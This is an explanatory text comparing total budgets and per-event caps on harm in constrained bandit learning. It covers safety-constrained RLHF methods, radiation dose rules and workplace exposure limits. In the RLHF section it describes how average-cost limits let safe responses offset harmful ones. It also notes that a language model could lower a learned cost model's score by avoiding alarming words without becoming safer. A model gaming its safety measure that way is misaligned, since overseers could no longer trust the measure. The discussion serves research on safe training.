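The simulation was relatively easy because the learner knew the cost of every kind of help. The researchers also chose the safety margin after trying several values. The method for doubling the step size never had to restart, so the simulation barely tested it.

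### Who bears the cost

In the court example, cost represents help, so a group loses out if the learner spends too little on it. When cost represents harm, the same program can concentrate the harm on one group. In the trial with younger and older patients, the harsh drug is safer for younger patients, so if α falls to 0.1, the best policy gives it to 4,000 of them and no older patients. All 1,000 injuries then happen to younger patients.

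| Rule | Younger patients injured | Older patients injured | Total cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget only | 1,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Equal numbers of injuries | 500 | 500 | 6,250 |

Equalizing the injuries moves 500 of them to older patients and gives up 750 cures, without reducing the total number of injuries. The unequal policy seems easier to defend here, since the group that bears the injuries also gets all the extra cures. This defence fails if the benefit goes to someone else. For example, a company that sends notifications through its app gains the revenue, while its customers bear the annoyance. Under a total budget, it may send nearly all the annoying notifications to whichever customers bring in the most revenue per complaint.

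A designer can prevent this by giving each group its own budget, which the algorithm treats as another resource. But a group's budget can be small even if the total is large. Suppose every patient has a 10 percent chance of injury. The standard deviation of the number of injuries is 3 percent of the mean among 10,000 patients, but 30 percent in a group of 100. The algorithm therefore has to leave a much larger share of the small group's budget unused to be confident of staying within it.

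## Average-harm limits in language-model training

Some methods for training language models to avoid harm have the same structure as a contextual bandit problem with a shared budget. The prompt is the context, the response is the arm, and the language model is the mixed policy. A reward model scores how helpful each response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Both are separate neural networks trained on human judgements.

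This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note that RLHF traditionally treats a whole response as a single step, which makes it a bandit problem.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined RLHF with a limit on cost. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence and privacy violations. The cost model learned from these judgements to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

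Dai and colleagues start with the goal that every response have a cost of at most zero. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost over prompts and responses instead. They set the limit, α, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

The method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ as the price of a unit of cost. Training favours responses with a high value of reward − λ × cost, and the price changes repeatedly by the rule

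λ ← λ · exp(ηλ(average cost − α)),

where η is a step size and the average is a moving one over recent responses. With λ = 1, η = 0.01 and an average 5 units above the limit, one update raises the price by about 5 percent. The limit works like a soft budget, because training continues when the average is too high.

After three rounds of training, people judged 2.5 percent of the responses to the evaluation prompts from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to be harmful, down from 53 percent. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm, between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight did.

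### Safe responses that offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The model's response to one prompt has a harm score of −10, and its response to the other has a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response is harmful. They call this "safety compensation". The same cancellation affects signed violation, but here it happens across prompts.

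The scale of the scores makes the problem worse. The cost model is trained so that a score is roughly the log-odds of harm, so a score of 5 corresponds to a 99.3 percent probability of harm and −10 to about 0.005 percent. Lowering the safe response's score from −10 to −20 would make almost no difference to safety, but it would offset another 10 units of cost elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by choosing training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to improve safety on these prompts because the model already met the limit. About a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

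Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), penalizes only positive cost. It replaces each response's cost with max(0, cost) before averaging, so the average in the example is 2.5, however low the safe response's cost is. Training on safe responses then aims only at helpfulness, while training on unsafe ones also aims to reduce cost.

RePO's penalty weight never falls, and it grows with the average positive cost up to a cap, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B. Peng and colleagues don't treat it as a Lagrange multiplier, because the usual theory requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. Positive cost can't go below zero, so no policy can meet this requirement when the limit is zero.

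If the penalty weight could grow without bound, the objective would be equivalent to a limit on every response. With a cap, the objective penalizes harmful responses but may not eliminate all of them. The table gives the results for two models. SACPO, one of the baselines, trains directly on pairs of responses, first for helpfulness and then for safety.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe responses, by cost model | Safe responses, by GPT-4o |
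|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 units below the limit of zero, yet 23 percent of its responses were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under 9 percent. It also slightly raised both models' average helpfulness scores, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

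The comparison is not perfectly controlled. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used baselines that other researchers had trained. For Llama, they used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF, which may account for part of the gap. GPT-4o, which they used as a second judge, also rated RePO safest, but it judged mostly different prompts, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the cost model's.

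### Limiting the worst responses

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the distribution of costs instead of the average. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the model's responses from lowest to highest and compares them, position by position, with those of the model before safety training. Wherever the new cost is lower, the reduction counts towards a required total, which was 10 in the experiments. The designer chooses the weight given to each position.

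Suppose training changes the starting model's costs from −10 and 5 to −30 and 5. With equal weights, the average reduction is 10, so the new model passes even though the harmful response is as bad as before. If only the worse half counts, the reduction is zero and the model fails. To prevent safety compensation, a designer therefore has to put the weight on the highest costs.

The experiments fit this explanation. They used Qwen2.5-3B, and the Safe RLHF version had a limit of −10 on average cost.

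| Training | Responses scored safe |
|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, weight concentrated around one position | 88% |
| RAD, weight only on the worst responses | 97% |

The last version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but more of its responses were safe, so a lower average doesn't always mean fewer harmful responses. It also tended to score lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness. Three other versions, which gave some weight to every position but more to the worst, reached 96 percent safe responses with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

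The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of deliberately harmful prompts not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version that counted only the worst responses was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29 percent of prompts, more harmful on 25 percent, and tied on the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

RAD with such weights limits the tail of the distribution rather than each response, so it still allows one extremely harmful response if the other responses in the tail improve enough.

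### Newer limits on the average

A model can also appear to meet an average limit by luck, because training uses only a sample of prompts. HC-RLHF, the method in Chittepu and colleagues' 2025 paper, deals with this in three steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train on the rest with a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
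3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the prompts set aside. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, for example, a test with 4,000 prompts and a 10 percent chance of error puts the bound about 0.2 above the measured average. Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with that error rate, and no returned model broke the limit. A method that failed exactly 10 percent of the time would have no failures in only about 4 percent of such experiments. They also ran one trial at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

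HC-RLHF still limits only the average. A model with costs of −10 on half its prompts and 5 on the other half would pass a test with a limit of zero, because its average cost is −2.5. Testing it on more prompts would make a pass more certain.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing price with a fixed penalty,

λ × max(0, average cost − α).

A large enough λ keeps the best policy's average cost from going far above the limit α. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, λ = 20 guarantees an excess of at most 0.05. The formula resembles RePO's but averages before it removes negative values. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so they incur no penalty when the limit is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle.

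The cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much safe responses can offset harmful ones. With an average limit of 0.05, at most 5 percent of responses can score 1, however safe the others are. Human evaluators compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They judged the resulting model's response more harmless on 677 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 455.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and applies the penalty for harm when the model is used. In the version with the strongest theoretical support, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a program picks the one with the highest value of reward − λ × harm, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Raising λ never increases the average harm of the ideal policy on which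 the method is based, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the lowest λ that meets the limit.

For Llama 3.2-3B, the weight on cost was 0.6, so a response's value is its reward minus 0.6 times its cost. Suppose a harmful response has reward 3 and cost 4, and a safe one has reward 1 and cost −2. Their values are 0.6 and 2.2, so the program picks the safe one. If the harmful response had reward 5, its value would be 2.6 and the program would pick it. LARA therefore limits average harm but still allows a harmful response if its reward is high enough.

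On 1,024 test prompts, this version balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF did better. LARA can also guide a model word by word, but its penalty on harm is then only a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee that average harm stays within the limit.

### A cost score is only an estimate of harm

The learner in the drug trials observes injuries, whereas in all these language-model methods it observes the cost model's prediction of how people would judge a response. People disagreed fairly often in these judgments, and Dai and colleagues reported 67 percent agreement between annotators on safety. Their cost models correctly classified 85 to 96 percent of test responses as safe or unsafe.

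The cost model that Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca-7B was the most accurate of these, with an error rate of 4.4 percent on its own test data. They used it both to train Alpaca-7B with RePO and to measure the result. It classified 3.9 percent of RePO's responses as unsafe, which is less than its error rate, so the true share could be quite different. GPT-4o rated SACPO's version of Alpaca-7B safer than Safe RLHF's, while the cost model rated Safe RLHF's version safer.

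Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, it classified a response as unsafe even though the response refused to help obtain government secrets and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They partly blame training with ranked pairs. Five responses give ten pairs but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero.

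They tested both cost models on responses to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. On a scale where 1 is best, Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32 on responses from two language models, while their own scored 0.91 and 0.96. The low scores suggest that Safe RLHF's cost model can do badly outside its test data. A language model trained against it could lower its measured cost by avoiding certain words without becoming safer.

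### The price is fixed before people use the model

Unlike going over budget early in a drug trial, producing harmful responses early in safety training needn't hurt any user, because the responses go to scoring models and annotators. The final model is the one that matters, but Lagrangian guarantees usually cover only the average policy, and Pandit and colleagues point out that a developer can't simply average the parameters of a large model.

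After a model is released, the penalty on harm no longer rises when average harm does. Suppose a model's average harm score is −8 on ordinary prompts and 2 on prompts from people seeking harmful answers. If 10 percent of prompts seek harmful answers, the overall average is −7, which is within a limit of zero. If that share rises to 90 percent, the average is 1, which exceeds the limit. A bandit algorithm that tracked its total harm would respond to the change, but the released model keeps behaving as before.

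HC-RLHF's guarantee relies on prompts after release resembling those in training, and LARA's penalty for harm depends on the prompts used to set it. Chittepu and colleagues suggest estimating LARA's penalty on many random resamples of those prompts and using one of the higher estimates. This allows for an unlucky sample but doesn't account for kinds of prompts missing from the original set. Dai and colleagues, whose method covers only single exchanges, recommend adding separate checks before and after the model responds.

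## Which harms suit a budget and which need a limit on each event

A budget counts every unit of cost equally, whichever round it falls in, but harm often depends on how the cost is spread across rounds. One large dose of a drug may poison a patient who could safely have taken the same amount in ten small doses. Whether a budget limits harm therefore depends on how harm grows with cost, who suffers it and whether they can recover.

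### How harm grows with cost

Let h(c) be the harm that a cost of c does in one round, with h(0) = 0. If harms add up across rounds, the total harm is h(C_1) + … + h(C_T), while a budget limits the total cost, C_1 + … + C_T.

If h is linear, so that each unit of cost does k units of harm, total harm is k times total cost. A budget of 2,000 then limits harm to 2,000k, and the timing of the costs makes no difference. Financial harm is usually linear. In the promotion campaign that Lin and colleagues study, a $100 credit costs the company $100 whoever gets it.

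For any other h, the same total cost can cause very different amounts of harm. The table compares three ways to spend a budget of 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

| Harm from a cost of c | 0.2 in every round | 0.5 in 4,000 rounds | 1 in 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| c² | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 if c is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| √c | 4,472 | 2,828 | 2,000 |

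If h(c) = c², each extra bit of cost does more harm than the last, so concentrated spending does five times as much harm as even spending. The budget still keeps total harm to at most 2,000, because no cost exceeds 1, but it doesn't steer the learner toward even spending, which does only 400. If harm occurs only when a round's cost reaches 0.5, even spending does no harm, and the most harmful pattern is to reach that threshold in as many rounds as possible.

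If h(c) = √c, each extra unit of c adds less harm than the one before, so a given total does the most harm when it is spread evenly over the rounds. For example, when roadworks wake a whole street, one very noisy night is better than five fairly noisy ones. A per-round limit would forbid the very noisy night and push the work into the five fairly noisy ones.

Harm depends on the cost that occurs in each round, not on the mean cost. If a policy gives the harsh drug B with probability 0.2 in every round and h(c) = c², the total harm is about 2,000, not the 400 calculated from the mean cost. A per-round limit on the policy spreads the risk evenly across rounds, but the harm still falls only in the rounds where B is given.

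A designer who knows h can subtract h(c) from the budget instead of c. The budget then limits total harm directly, whatever the shape of h. The algorithms for total budgets still work for a list of separate arms, because they need only a number between 0 and 1 from each round.

Often nobody knows the shape that well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discusses this problem in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule it proposed in July 2026. Radiation damages tissue such as skin only above a threshold dose, so a fixed limit below the threshold prevents that damage. For cancer, the NRC uses a model in which the risk is proportional to the dose. The model is uncertain at very low doses, but scientists have not established a threshold below which the risk disappears. The NRC considered relying on fixed limits for both harms but concluded that the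 evidence did not support this for cancer. A limit on each dose can keep the cancer risk low but can't eliminate it.

### Small doses that add up

If harm has no threshold, doses that each meet a per-round limit can still add up to a lot of damage. In the United States, the limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that someone who received that dose every year for 70 years would have an extra 0.35 percent chance of dying from cancer, on top of an average risk of about 20 percent. The limit for workers is 50 mSv per year. A worker who received that dose every year for 40 years would accumulate 2,000 mSv and, at the same risk per mSv, have an extra chance of about 10 percent of dying from cancer.

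In bandit problems, a limit on each action also lets total harm grow with the number of rounds. An arm that causes 0.2 units of harm per play always meets a limit of 0.2, but playing it every round causes 2,000 units after 10,000 rounds and 200,000 after a million. If a total of 500 is too much, the learner needs a budget as well.

Different kinds of harm can also add up within a single round. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2016) require employers to divide the concentration of each air pollutant in a mixture by its limit and keep the sum of the results at or below 1. Two chemicals that are each at 60 percent of their limits give a sum of 1.2, so the mixture breaks the rule even though neither chemical exceeds its own limit. Most bandit models would allow this mixture because they check each resource separately. A designer can fix this by adding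 a resource whose consumption is the sum of the fractions.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose each play of an unsafe arm has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A learner that plays the arm 2,000 times causes at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86 percent. With 50 plays, the probability is about 5 percent.

A guarantee that the number of unsafe plays grows only like √T over T rounds doesn't help much when a single unsafe play can cause a catastrophe. It might allow 100 unsafe plays in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. If each unsafe play independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one rises from about 10 percent to 63 percent, even though the share of unsafe rounds falls by a factor of ten.

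A budget that doesn't grow with T can still limit this risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is no higher than the sum of the chances in each round, so a total budget of 0.05 keeps that chance at or below 5 percent. That budget covers 50 unsafe plays, whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million.

The learner can't safely measure the chance of a catastrophe by trial and error. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 0.1 percent, it would need about 3,000 plays without a catastrophe. If the chance is exactly 0.1 percent, a test of that length causes at least one catastrophe about 95 percent of the time.

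Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. In their model, a round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. A perfectly safe round has a payoff of 1, which leaves the product unchanged, so it can't make up for a risky one.

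The learner in this model can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in a problem without catastrophes, their algorithm's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero as the run gets longer.

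*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers the sum of the shortfalls, which measures total irreversible damage rather than the chance of a single disaster. Under either measure, the goal is for total regret to shrink towards zero as runs get longer. Most of the algorithms described so far are designed only to make the average regret per round shrink towards zero.

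### Harm to separate people

A budget may be unsuitable even for reversible harm if the people harmed are not the ones who benefit when the learner is careful. Chen and colleagues object to total budgets in clinical trials for this reason. Charging the budget for h(c) wouldn't solve this problem, because the budget would still add up harms across patients.

If the same patient comes for ten visits, a light dose on one visit may give the body time to recover from a stronger dose on another, so a budget for that patient can make sense. If every patient comes only once, a budget for each patient is the same as a per-round limit.

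The app that sends notifications falls between these cases. With a budget for each customer, the company could send an annoying message to someone who had just had a quiet week, but it could not use one customer's quiet week to offset another's bad one. These budgets would be so small, though, that the algorithm would have to leave a large share of each one unused.

### How exposure rules combine an average and a cap

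Workplace rules on toxic gases average exposure over time, but they do so for each employee. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of "Substance A", which has three limits:

- an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) over an eight-hour shift
- a ceiling of 25 ppm
- a peak of 50 ppm, which allows the concentration to exceed the ceiling for at most 10 minutes per shift.

The average works like a total budget for the shift. Ten minutes at 50 ppm use up about a tenth of it, so the employee's exposure can average at most about 9.1 ppm for the rest of the shift. Without the ceiling and peak limits, an employee could breathe 480 ppm for ten minutes and clean air for the remaining time, and still meet the average.

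Not every substance needs all three. Chlorine has only a ceiling of 1 ppm, while carbon dioxide has only an average limit of 5,000 ppm. An employer that can't measure the concentration instantly may assess even a ceiling as a 15-minute average.

Michigan's workplace safety agency, MIOSHA, also restricts how often high exposures occur. For some substances, an employee's exposure may exceed the average limit, up to a higher short-term limit, at most four times per shift, with at least 60 minutes between occurrences. Neither a budget nor a per-round limit restricts frequency in this way. A bandit algorithm with such a rule would have to track the time since the last high-exposure play.

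Radiation dose limits for workers allow some averaging over years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends at most 20 mSv per year, averaged over defined five-year periods, and never more than 50 mSv in a single year (ICRPaedia, *Dose limits*). The EU's radiation safety directive (EU, 2013) sets a limit of 20 mSv in every year, but national authorities may allow up to 50 mSv in a year in special circumstances, as long as the average over any five consecutive years stays at or below 20 mSv.

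If doses are averaged over fixed five-year periods, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. The EU's rolling average allows at most 100 mSv over the same four years.

The United States limits workers' radiation doses to 50 mSv a year, with no lower limit on the average over several years. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC's proposal would allow up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stays below 50 mSv. The permitted five-year total would still be about 250 mSv. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, the proposal would therefore let workers take more of the risk in a single year without raising the total allowed over five years.

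Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that the NRC should not extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. The current rules have no lifetime limit either, but her objection still has some merit. A worker who reaches 50 mSv in a busy year now normally has to stop, and may receive very little in the quiet years that follow. Under the proposal, the worker could continue working, so actual lifetime doses could rise even though the permitted maximum would not.

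US rules also require licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are well within the limits. This makes sense if harm is linear, because every reduction prevents some harm. The NRC proposes to drop the principle. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported in July that the agency expected to finish the new rules in the coming months.

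Under the proposal, the NRC would accept a cost-benefit test for doses below the limits. A licensee could decline a protective measure that costs more than $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) for every 10 mSv it spares one person. Shielding that spares ten workers 10 mSv each, for example, would be worth up to $52,000. The $5,200 figure works like a fixed dual price. The test adds up harm across workers, while the annual and five-year limits protect each worker separately.

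### A cap and a budget in a bandit problem

A bandit algorithm can combine the two in a similar way, by removing every arm whose mean cost is above a cap and then spending a budget on the remaining arms. The table below adds a drug C (reward 0.6, cost 0.3) to drugs A (reward 0.5, no cost) and B (reward 1, cost 1), and shows the best play under each rule with 10,000 patients and α = 0.2. The last two columns assume that C causes a reaction of severity 0.3 in every patient.

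| Rule | Best play | Cures | Total cost | Harm if h(c) = c² | Harm if h(c) = √c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 2,000 | B 2,000 times, A 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget of 2,000 and a cap of 0.4 | C 6,667 times, A 3,333 | 5,667 | 2,000 | 600 | about 3,650 |
| Action limit of 0.2 | A 10,000 times | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If harm grows with the square of the cost, the cap prevents 70 percent of it and gives up only 333 cures. The action limit prevents the remaining 30 percent but gives up another 667 cures. If mild reactions are nearly as bad as severe ones, the cap increases total harm, because it replaces 2,000 severe reactions with 6,667 mild ones.

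The result also changes if C's cost of 0.3 is the chance of a serious injury. The first two rules then both lead to about 2,000 serious injuries, and the cap gives up 333 cures without preventing any injuries. It does ensure that no patient gets a drug with more than a 30 percent risk, which may be valuable in itself. But to prevent the injuries, a designer would have to limit realized costs.

The learner doesn't know at the start which arms are above the cap. It can rule them out with Chen and colleagues' optimistic test and use a budget algorithm to choose among the rest. Based on the leading term of their bound, the test takes about ten plays to rule out B. All costs count towards the same budget, including those of removed arms. If even ten plays of B are too many, the learner can use pessimistic cost estimates instead, but it then needs other evidence to get started.

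*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the cap from the budget instead. Before each action, a program sets a maximum cost based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the situation. The simplest rule would divide the remaining budget by the number of remaining rounds. For example, with 1,000 units left for 4,000 rounds, the cap would be 0.25 units.

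That simple rule protects the budget better than it protects patients. If the learner spent nothing in the first 8,000 rounds, it would have 2,000 units left for 2,000 rounds, so the cap would be 1 and the last 2,000 patients could all get the harsh drug. A cap meant to prevent injuries has to depend on what a patient can tolerate, regardless of how much of the budget is left.

### When a per-round limit prevents useful learning

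A strict per-round limit is hardest to defend when the learner can only find out whether an action is safe by trying it. The new drug in the earlier example cures everyone but is equally likely to injure nobody or everybody. A learner with an action limit of 0.2 can't try it, so it gives all 10,000 patients drug A and cures 5,000.

With a budget of one injury, the learner can give the new drug to one patient. If that patient is injured, everyone else gets A. Otherwise, everyone else gets the new drug. On average, this plan cures about 7,500 people and causes half an injury. A drug that injures only some patients would have to be tested on more people, but the budget could still be small and wouldn't have to grow in proportion to the number of patients.

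Such an exploration budget allows harm only from arms whose safety is still uncertain, while a total budget of αT also allows the continued use of arms already known to be harmful. Someone who rejects the 2,000 harsh treatments in the trial with A and B can therefore still accept a few unsafe plays in order to learn. Chen and colleagues take roughly this position.

A learner can try new arms even under a running budget. Before Elumar and colleagues' learner plays an arm for the first time, it skips rounds until its accumulated allowance could cover the highest possible cost. With an allowance of α = 0.2 per round and a highest cost of 1, this takes at most five rounds per arm, so the learner can try ten arms within 50 rounds. For an advertiser or a shop, a failed test wastes only a little money, so an action limit would prevent this learning without protecting anyone.

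### Questions for choosing a limit

- Does twice the cost do twice the harm? If so, a budget on cost is enough. If harm rises steeply above some level, each event needs a cap below that level. If small costs do most of the harm, the budget should charge for the harm itself.
- Does the same person bear the costs of different rounds? A company can offset an expensive week with a cheap one. Patients who each come once cannot, so the limit has to cover each treatment.
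- How long does recovery take? A quiet morning can make up for a bad afternoon only if the body clears the substance within the day. If nobody can undo the harm, the permitted total has to stay the same however long the run lasts.
- Does the learner know an action's cost in advance? *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) enforces a hard budget by removing every action that costs more than is left. That method can't prevent dangerously low blood sugar, which depends on how the patient's body responds. A limit on that kind of harm needs a safety margin, and usually a known safe starting point.
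- Is there another way to find out what is safe? If a mentor or earlier data can supply the answer, a strict limit on each event does little to hold up learning. If not, a small exploration budget may be worth the harm it allows, unless a single failure would be a catastrophe.
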